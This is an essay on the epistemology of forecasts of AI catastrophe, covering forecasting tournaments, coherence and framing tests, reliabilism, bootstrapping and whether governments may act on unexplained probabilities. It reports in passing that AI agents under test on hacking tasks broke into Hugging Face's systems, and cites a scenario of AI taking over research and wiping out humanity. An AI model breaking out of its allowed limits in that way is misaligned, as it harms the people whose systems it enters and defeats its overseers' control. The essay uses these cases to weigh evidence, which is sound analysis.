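People often assume that others think as they do, and someone who does this will predict the median badly if her own view is unusual, whether or not it is correct. The medians for extinction were 0.38% and 3%, so nearly all the participants whose views were far from the median in percentage points were worried ones, and the most worried participants did overestimate how worried others were. If most participants had said 30%, sceptics who made the same mistake would have been the poor predictors. The link between good prediction and low estimates may therefore show where the majority stood, and little about whether it was right.

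Another problem for the next tournament, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, is that participants can start from the published medians and adjust them slightly, so forecasts may converge without new evidence. A forecaster who knows nothing about AI could now do well by looking up two medians. Our researcher might be reliable and still do badly if she assumed that other people had learned what she has.

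### Probabilities that do not fit together

A coherence check tests whether a person's probabilities follow the rules of probability. The chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't must add up to 100%, and an event can't be more likely than a wider event that includes it.

Suppose the researcher says that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 10%. Some weeks later, her colleague asks how likely it is that the century will pass without one, and she says 85%. The two probabilities should add up to 100%. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who breaks this rule could have given different probabilities that would be more accurate whatever happens, as measured by the Brier score. The researcher could have said 12.5% and 87.5%. If a catastrophe happens, her squared errors add up to 0.9² + 0.85² = 1.5325, compared with 1.53125 for the alternative. If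 none happens, they add up to 0.0325, compared with 0.03125. Her total error is higher by 0.00125 either way, so we know without waiting for the outcome that her answers can't both be accurate.

The colleague can check more than two numbers. He might ask her for the chance that anyone builds AI systems much more capable than people this century, and she might say 40%, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if someone does and none if nobody does. These answers imply a 6% chance of catastrophe, so if she still says 10%, she has to change at least one of the figures. This check suits a forecaster who can't state her grounds, because she only has to give more probabilities.

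But a coherence test doesn't tell the incoherent researcher which figure to change, and it is easy to pass. Someone who gives catastrophe 99.99% and its absence 0.01% is coherent, and so is someone who reverses those figures. If the right figure for catastrophe is 6%, the incoherent researcher is much closer to it than the first of these forecasters. A forecaster can also use a calculator to make her probabilities coherent without learning anything about AI. Large inconsistencies are therefore good evidence that a forecaster is unreliable, but consistency is only weak evidence that she is reliable.

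The tournament's published figures allow a few checks of this kind. The superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 from AI, nuclear war, engineered and natural diseases, and natural disasters add up to about 0.47%, but their median for extinction from any cause is 1%. A single person with these numbers would have to put more than half of the risk on causes that the organisers didn't ask about. That could be reasonable, and a group's medians can also have this gap when every forecaster is coherent. If several people each worry about a different danger, the median for the total will be high although the median for each danger is low.

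After the tournament, the organisers also asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who answered put extinction by 2100 at 1% on that assumption. Their median without it was 0.225%. Someone who held both views could give AGI by 2070 a chance of at most 22.5% (0.225 / 1), because a higher chance would by itself push her risk of extinction above 0.225%. The experts' figures were 6% with the assumption and 2% without it, which allow a chance of up to a third.

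In the institute's follow-up study, the sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters, gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. This may not contradict the earlier figures, because the questions were different and not all the same people answered them. But someone who accepted all the figures would have to expect most of the change between 2070 and 2100, and a colleague could reasonably ask her whether she does.

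### Questions that come due on the way

Some of the researcher's predictions about the next few years might bear on her forecast for the century. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes using conditional trees to find them. A forecaster names an early event, gives its probability, and then gives the probability of the final outcome with and without it. Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that AI systems will be strong programmers by 2030. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 18% if they are and 2% if they aren't. Her current forecast is 0.5 × 18% + 0.5 × 2%, or 10%.

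We will know in 2030 whether AI systems became strong programmers, so we can score the 50%. We can also check whether she then moves to 18% or 2%. If she stays at 10% and can't point to anything else that has changed, she was wrong about what her forecast depended on. But we will never be able to score the 18% or the 2%. The early event tests her view of how fast AI will improve, but not the link between that and catastrophe.

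To choose early events worth asking about, the proposal defines an Evidence Ratio:

Evidence Ratio = |mean P(X given A) − mean P(X given not A)| / (ε + average spread within the two branches)

Here X is a later event, A is the early event, the means are taken over a panel of forecasters, the spread is the standard deviation of their answers, and ε is a small constant. In the proposal's example, a forecaster gives a 45% chance of annual world economic growth above 15% by 2045 if AI is good at programming by 2030, and 10% if it isn't. If a panel's mean answers were also 45% and 10%, with a standard deviation of 10 points in each case, the ratio would be about 3.5. If A were the Red Sox winning the World Series, the ratio would be 0, because the result wouldn't change anyone's forecast of growth.

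A high ratio means the panel agrees that A matters. A panel with a mistaken theory of how AI leads to disaster might also produce a very high ratio. So we can use the ratio to find the questions that would change forecasters' minds, but doing well on them is evidence that a forecaster is reliable about AI catastrophe only if the panel's theory is right.

The worried and sceptical forecasters in the follow-up study looked for questions that would change minds, but found that even the ones they chose might have little effect.

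Detailed scenarios also contain predictions that can be checked early. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, describes AI systems taking over AI research within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the first part of the scenario with what happened. Good grades would be a reason to trust them over people who expected much slower or faster progress in 2025. But the scenario has two endings, one in which AI wipes out humanity and one in which people keep control, and both follow the same story up to 2027. Grades for 2025 therefore give no reason to think one ending more likely than the other. Lifland and Kokotajlo were also grading their own work, and a sceptic might judge differently how far a vague prediction came true.

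Incidents in which AI agents act outside their limits bear more directly on whether people can keep control. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described the break-in in a report that August. The break-in favours a worried forecaster over a sceptic only if the forecaster had given such an event a higher probability beforehand. If she had said 30% and the sceptic 10%, it would favour her view of how AI agents behave by 3 to 1. If both had said 30%, it would favour neither of them, however alarming it was.

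We can't assume that the worried forecaster and the sceptic would have given different odds. A reader of the institute's announcement quotes its report as finding "surprisingly high levels of agreement" between the participants most and least concerned about AI on 45 short-run indicators. We also can't rely on people's later accounts of what they expected. A worried forecaster will remember fearing that agents would ignore their limits, and a sceptic will remember saying that people would notice when they did. To learn which of them was the better judge, we would need forecasts that each had written down before July.

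### Whether the number responds to the right things

A forecaster's estimate should change when she learns something relevant to the risk, and stay the same when only the wording of the question changes. An experimenter could test for both in a week.

The public's answers in odds and in percentages differed a million-fold, which suggests that wording can greatly affect the answers people give. One reader of the institute's announcement suggested that 0.1% sounds like a low estimate and 1 in 1,000 sounds like a high one, though they are equal. If so, someone who wants to say "possible but very unlikely" will write down quite different probabilities in the two formats. Another reader proposed repeating the experiment with different example probabilities to find out how much of the effect comes from the examples.

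Other surveys suggest a similar problem with words. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* reports that when Americans chose from a scale of words, an estimated 66% thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". In a later survey that asked for a percentage chance by 2100, the median answer was 15% and the mean was 26%. If the same people had answered both surveys, at least about one in six would have called extinction not at all likely and also given it a chance of 15% or more. Opinion may have changed between the surveys, and the later question set a deadline. Even so, it is hard to believe that most respondents already had a definite credence that the questions merely brought out.

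Professional forecasters are probably more consistent, as the institute's employee argued. But they would have to be much more consistent for their disagreements to be taken at face value. The experts' median forecast for extinction by AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. If the choice of format changed either group's answers by a factor of ten, that change would be larger than the difference between the groups.

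The researcher could easily pass a simple version of this test, because she remembers that her number is 10% and can convert it to "1 in 10" when someone asks for odds. A better test would keep her from converting the figure. Her colleague could ask her on different days whether a catastrophe is more or less likely than drawing a particular card from a pack, or than other events whose probabilities he knows. If her answers put the risk near 10% on some days and near 1% on others, the figure she remembers doesn't express a settled credence. If they always put it near 10%, she has a settled credence, but it may still be wrong, since even a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is unaffected by irrelevant things.

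So we also need to know whether she responds to relevant evidence. The colleague could show her two reports that differ in only one respect, such as whether a control technique worked on the larger models, and see whether her estimate changes. If she gives the same figure either way, her claim to have been influenced by such failures is doubtful. But we can't say how much her estimate should change without knowing how strong the evidence is, which is part of what forecasters disagree about. Someone who has already taken many such results into account should hardly change their estimate.

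The same difficulty affects what we can learn from the tournament, where few people changed their minds. Karger and colleagues suspect that the participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest instead that there is little evidence about AI catastrophe that should change anyone's mind. If they are right, a forecaster who kept her view may have responded reasonably, but her forecast still depends mostly on what she believed when she started.

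### How much a passed test is worth

Suppose the colleague thinks there is a 30% chance that the researcher is a reliable judge of the risk. He gives her a coherence check that 95% of reliable forecasters and 80% of unreliable ones would pass, because most people who work with numbers can make their probabilities add up. If she passes, the chance that she is reliable becomes

(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 34%

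Suppose also that he would accept her 10% if he knew she was reliable, and would otherwise keep his own estimate of 1%. The last column of the table gives the average of the two estimates, weighted by how likely he thinks she is to be reliable.

| What happens | Chance if she is reliable | Chance if she is not | He thinks she is reliable | His estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | – | – | 30% | 3.7% |
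| She passes the coherence check | 95% | 80% | 34% | 4.0% |
| She fails the coherence check | 5% | 20% | 10% | 1.9% |
| She passes a test that few unreliable forecasters pass | 95% | 20% | 67% | 7.0% |

Passing the coherence check raises his estimate by only 0.3 percentage points, while failing it would roughly halve the estimate. The test in the bottom row would be far more useful. For AI catastrophe, such a test would probably have to be a near-term question on which reliable and unreliable forecasters gave very different odds, and those questions are hard to find.

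Passing several easy tests may be no better evidence of reliability than passing one, because the same habits help a person keep her probabilities consistent, give the same answer in odds and percentages, and guess what other forecasters will say. Someone careful with numbers will tend to pass all these tests, even if she has no idea whether people can control advanced AI. If the tests were independent and each as informative as the coherence check, five passes would raise the colleague's estimate that the forecaster is reliable from 30% to about 50%. If anyone who passes one test would pass them all, the estimate after five passes should be 34%, the same as after one pass.

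## When others may rely on a forecast without reasons

Suppose the researcher's judgement is good, so that a reliabilist could count her as justified in her 10%. Her colleague, whom she has told only the number, does not become justified in believing it just because she is. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a listener choosing between rival speakers, and observes that a justification that exists only in a speaker's mind is no use to him. The listener has to go by what he knows himself, including anything the speakers tell him in their own defence.

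### What the colleague has to go on

Tyler Burge holds that we are entitled to accept what people tell us unless we have stronger reasons not to, and Richard Foley thinks it reasonable to give weight to other people's opinions even when we know nothing about their reliability. Goldman does not try to refute them, but he points out that what we learn about a speaker can easily outweigh this initial trust. When someone on the street states a sophisticated theorem, we have more reason to believe a mathematics professor than a nine-year-old. A man resting in a parked car with his eyes closed might believe a voice describing the passing traffic until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded.

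Trusting speakers by default doesn't help when they contradict one another. The colleague has heard 10% from the researcher, a much lower figure from LeCun and 99.99% from Yampolskiy, and he can't accept them all. Even a reliabilist should want him to have evidence about the researcher. A reliabilist might say he needs none if his habit of believing people like her is reliable, but he knows that the same habit would have led him to accept several incompatible numbers. That knowledge is a defeater unless he has some reason to trust her over the others.

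*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two ways to choose between experts who disagree. The listener can try to settle the issue himself, which is unpromising if the experts know far more than he does, or he can assess how reliable they are. The researcher's silence makes it even harder for her colleague to settle the issue himself, because she has given him no argument to examine, so he has to assess her reliability. Goldman compares this to a juror's task when two eyewitnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. The juror can find out whether each witness was there and how well each can see. Nobody has witnessed an AI catastrophe, so the colleague can only ask whether the researcher has been well placed to learn about its possible causes, and how good she is at learning from what she sees.

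Two kinds of evidence about her ability would be strong enough for him to adopt her number. One is a record of correct answers in the same domain, since people with excellent judgement in one field often have poor judgement in another. The other is success in a field that weeds out people who get things wrong. Few of us can check a mathematics professor's proofs, but other mathematicians can, and someone whose proofs kept failing would be unlikely to become a professor. AI safety can weed out people who run bad experiments but not people whose estimates of catastrophe are wrong. It may even favour worried people, since Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that a high p(doom) has become a way to signal commitment to the cause.

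If the colleague thinks there is a 30% chance that she is reliable, he can move partway toward her number, from his own 1% to 3.7%, as in the earlier example. But he needs some basis for the 30%. If he works in the field, he could judge her by how often her other opinions about AI match his, which the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls direct calibration. This is reasonable where his opinions are well tested, but on the chance of catastrophe it would mainly lead him to trust people who already agree with him.

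### Why she cannot vouch for herself

The researcher might offer to check her own reliability by forming judgements on fifty questions about the future of AI and asking herself whether each one was correct. If she consulted nothing else, she would count every judgement as correct, even if she were unreliable.

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel objected in 2000 that reliabilism seems to approve of this kind of reasoning, which philosophers call bootstrapping. In his example, which Beddor discusses, Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has never checked whether it is reliable. On Monday she sees that it reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs, she infers that the gauge was accurate on Monday. After doing the same every day until Friday, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Her eyesight is reliable, the gauge is reliable, and so is generalising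 from several cases, so each step seems to pass the reliabilist's test, even though she has compared the gauge only with itself.

Beddor answers that Roxanne should conditionalise on what she has learned, which is only what the gauge said. Her beliefs about the tank came from the gauge, so they add no evidence about it. Suppose she starts out 80% confident that the gauge works and thinks that otherwise it is stuck on "full". She drives a lot, so she thinks a working gauge would have only a 10% chance of reading "full" five days running. After five such readings, her confidence should be

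(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 29%

The readings that seemed to confirm the gauge's accuracy should have made Roxanne doubt it. Jonathan Weisberg had already proposed a special rule against such reasoning, under which beliefs drawn from some evidence cannot make that evidence support a conclusion more strongly than it does by itself. Beddor shows that the rule follows from conditionalising. He also argues that conditionalising is, under certain conditions, the most reliable way to revise credences, so he can criticise Roxanne's reasoning without giving up reliabilism.

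This shows how far Roxanne's confidence should move, but not whether she was justified in starting at 80%. On Beddor's theory, she can't discover that by thinking about the gauge. Similarly, the researcher might be justified in starting out confident in her own judgement, but checking her judgements against themselves should not raise that confidence.

Alston called arguments of a related kind epistemically circular. We can't show that our senses are reliable without using them, for instance to read the results of an eye test. Alston thought such an argument could still justify someone in believing its conclusion if the senses are in fact reliable. It would not help someone who doubted them, and the researcher's colleague is in the doubter's position. An unreliable forecaster who consulted only her own judgement would also find that she was always right, so the researcher's report of success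 should leave the colleague's estimate at 30%. The researcher's past forecasts could change his estimate only if events had shown whether they were right.

### Reasons a government can give

Narayanan and Kapoor say that someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby does not have to give reasons, because people can take the odds or leave them, but people have no such choice about government policy. They argue that in a liberal democracy, the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is restrictions on releasing AI models openly, which would burden particular people and companies because of a speculative risk. A minister who wanted to act on the 10% would therefore have to explain that probability to them, and could get the explanation only from the forecaster.

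They do not object to academic forecasting and accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. So the researcher may use her 10% forecast to choose what to work on. The exemption is harder to apply to a company that builds powerful AI systems, since the risk it privately decides is acceptable affects people who never agreed to it.

One reply is that governments already act on expert judgements that nobody can fully explain. Courts rely on psychiatrists' assessments of whether a patient is dangerous, and ministers rely on intelligence assessments whose basis they can't publish. But the patient can usually ask for another opinion, and a court or committee can often question the expert and check how accurate her past assessments were. People can therefore challenge these judgements even when part of the reasoning is unexplained. If a company challenged the researcher's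 10%, she could say nothing about its basis, and there would be no earlier catastrophe forecasts to check.

Two imaginary cases help to separate legitimacy from knowledge. Suppose a forecaster has watched a thousand other planets develop advanced AI, and her written forecasts were calibrated, though she can't explain how she makes them. A minister could publish the forecaster's record, and anyone who rejected her next forecast would have to say why it should be an exception. Now suppose the minister has a power like Norman's and reliably foresees a catastrophe, but has no evidence to show others. A reliabilist might say that the minister knows it is coming, but the minister still could not give a company any reason to accept a ban.

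So a government needs a reason it can show to citizens, and this could be a reason to trust the forecaster rather than her own reasons for the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a track record can provide such a reason in other fields. Their case against using the 10% therefore depends heavily on their claim that nobody can have a relevant record, which is a claim about knowledge. Their argument that records can't expose exaggerated small risks is weaker than they suggest, because shared questions make such exaggeration much easier to detect. Their point that AI catastrophe is unlike anything forecasters have been scored on is harder to answer.

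The comparison with asteroids supports them on this. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that wiped out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts. They can extrapolate from these to the frequency of large ones, and a government could publish that calculation.

### Whether low estimates need reasons too

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that everyone who takes a position on AI policy is forecasting, with or without numbers. Hickman, who worked at Metaculus at the time, says that Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk "negligible". That is not quite fair, because they only ask for policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. But they do make a forecast when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of catastrophe, and they leave the argument for this to a later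 essay. A reader of their essay pointed out that if the risk is too uncertain for a government to justify restrictions, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restrictions would make it worse.

Narayanan and Kapoor say in a note that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict freedom, and that low estimates would need the same scrutiny if anyone used them to justify restrictions. This is a reasonable rule about who has to persuade whom before a government acts, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. A minister who finds no good argument for a 10% risk has not found one for 0.01%, and people who would bear the risk could fairly ask why the government allows it. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that we can't be confident of surviving is enough to call for precautions and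 urgent research. If that is right, someone who rejects precautions because the risk is too small has to defend an estimate below 1%.

Hickman also thinks that numbers make it easier to see where people disagree. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. If a cyberattack used AI to shut down the American power grid for a day, the sceptic would raise their estimate to one in a thousand and the worried person would raise theirs to 10.2%. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance, and the worried person gives it 80%. But the sceptic's numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already makes the risk at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated figure. Hickman seems not to have noticed this, but the mistake supports her case for using numbers, since nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only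 called a catastrophe very unlikely.

She adds that unexplained probabilities can be useful while events are unfolding. On 15 December 2021, the combined Metaculus forecast gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. It rose to 45% by 28 January and to 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a single success that she selected afterwards, and forecasters have been scored many times on geopolitical questions like it.

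### Which decisions depend on the number

Some measures are worth taking whether or not the researcher is reliable. Suppose a catastrophe would do harm L, and a measure costing C would remove a share r of the risk. If we judge it by expected costs and benefits, it is worthwhile when the probability of catastrophe p is high enough that

p > C / (r × L)

The figures below are invented and count the harm of a catastrophe as 1,000 units.

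| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Worthwhile if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap safety research | 2 | a half | 0.4% |
| Strict limits on development, if they work well | 25 | a half | 5% |
| Strict limits on development, if they work badly | 25 | a tenth | 25% |

The colleague would support the cheap research even on his own estimate of 1%, so he doesn't need to know whether to trust her. He would reject the strict limits if his estimate were 3.7%. He would accept them if she passed a test that raised his estimate to 7% and he expected the limits to work well. If they work badly, even her estimate of 10% is too low to justify them.

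The researcher's number gives no information about r. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that policymakers need to know how much an intervention would change the risk, which p(doom) doesn't measure. To estimate this, they need some idea of how the catastrophe would happen. Limits on training large models might do a lot to prevent people from losing control of AI, but much less to stop someone from using existing models to engineer a virus. If the researcher can't say which danger her 10% mostly reflects, the minister can't tell which measure to choose, even with proof that she is reliable. Hinton's list of worries would be more useful for making that choice than a well-calibrated number.

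The calculation also becomes unhelpful if we count extinction as almost infinitely bad. Nearly any measure that reduces the risk is then worthwhile, whether the probability is 10% or one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief rational because the reward would be infinite. They prefer policies that would do more good than harm across a range of possible risks. The cheap research in this example would be one such policy.

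### Machines that cannot explain themselves

People already rely on computers whose workings nobody can fully follow. Philosophers have asked what justifies this, and their answers also apply to a person who gives a forecast without reasons. In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed computational reliabilism. Under this theory, as Schmidt and Blatt (2026) report in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, someone is justified in believing a computer simulation's result if a reliable computational process produced the belief. Durán later extended the theory to some forms of machine learning.

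Durán and Formanek's theory is stricter than Goldman's, because they also expect the user to have reasons for thinking the process reliable. They list four sources of such reasons: engineers' checks that a program does what they intended and that its results match reality, their tests of whether the results hold up under different assumptions, the system's past performance, and experts' knowledge.

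The colleague can find a little of this kind of evidence about the researcher. He can vary the conditions by asking her the same question in odds and in percentages, and her near-term forecasts give him a partial record of her past performance. But nobody can compare her estimates of catastrophe with reality, and the experts who might endorse her method give very different figures themselves. Computational reliabilism therefore does not justify him in relying on her 10% estimate.

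Schmidt and Blatt argue that we should judge the machine and its user together. If a rescue robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may take this to be beyond doubt, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The same output can therefore lead to a reliable belief in one person and an unreliable one in another. People also interpret forecasts differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, a figure that others would find terrifying. A minister could get a well-calibrated 10% from the researcher and still misjudge the risk by treating it as a "no".

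They also argue that the standard of reliability should rise with the stakes. Someone who remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays may reasonably go home on Friday when missing the deadline would mean a small fine, but should check the opening hours when missing it would be disastrous. Some philosophers don't accept that practical stakes affect whether a belief is justified, but even they could agree that a minister needs stronger evidence before imposing costly restrictions than the colleague needs before changing his research topic. High stakes also make it dangerous to ignore a warning, so they are a reason to look for better evidence rather than simply dismiss the forecaster.

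Since most users can't assess a system themselves, Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. Forecasting tournaments already do something like this when they identify superforecasters, though only on questions whose answers become known. Schmidt and Blatt would also require developers to describe to certifiers the system's main parts, its design choices and the problems they expect. The researcher could give a certifier her reading list, but she can't describe how she got from it to her 10% forecast.

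Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, accept that reliability can justify believing a machine. If a program trained on millions of photographs almost always identifies birds correctly, we can believe it without knowing how it works. But they warn that such programs may fail on inputs unlike those they learned from. Dragonflies find water by how it polarises light, and they often land in pools of oil, which polarises light even more strongly. A forecaster who learned her cues from today's AI systems could similarly misjudge much more capable ones.

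But Smart and colleagues distinguish believing an output from acting on it against someone. Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. The prisoner can't argue with the program or add circumstances it left out. Smart and colleagues conclude that reliability is not enough for decisions like these, because people must be able to contest the decision and hold someone responsible for it. They propose surrounding the machine with human procedures that make this possible. Such procedures could also let a government use an unexplained forecast as one piece of evidence, provided officials could give other reasons and remained answerable for the decision.

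Language models can now act as forecasters, as they do in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. In some ways, they are easier to assess than the researcher. An experimenter can put a thousand questions about unlikely events to the same model, reword each one and prevent the model from seeing its earlier answers. The questions must concern events after the model's training data ends, or it may only be recalling what happened. A good score would still measure accuracy on settled questions, so the same gap between those questions and catastrophe would remain. Agreement among many copies of a model wouldn't add much, since they would share its mistakes.

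Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that large language models can reliably pass on information whose basis people have already established, but have no reflective justification of their own for it. This would explain why we might trust a model about the boiling point of ethanol. Nobody has established the chance of AI catastrophe, so on Hila's account there is no settled answer for a model to pass on. A model may combine published arguments usefully, or it may repeat a typical published estimate.

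Unlike the researcher, a language model will readily give an argument for its forecast. That makes it more convenient for a minister who has to explain a policy, but the argument may not be what produced the forecast, as is also the case with people.
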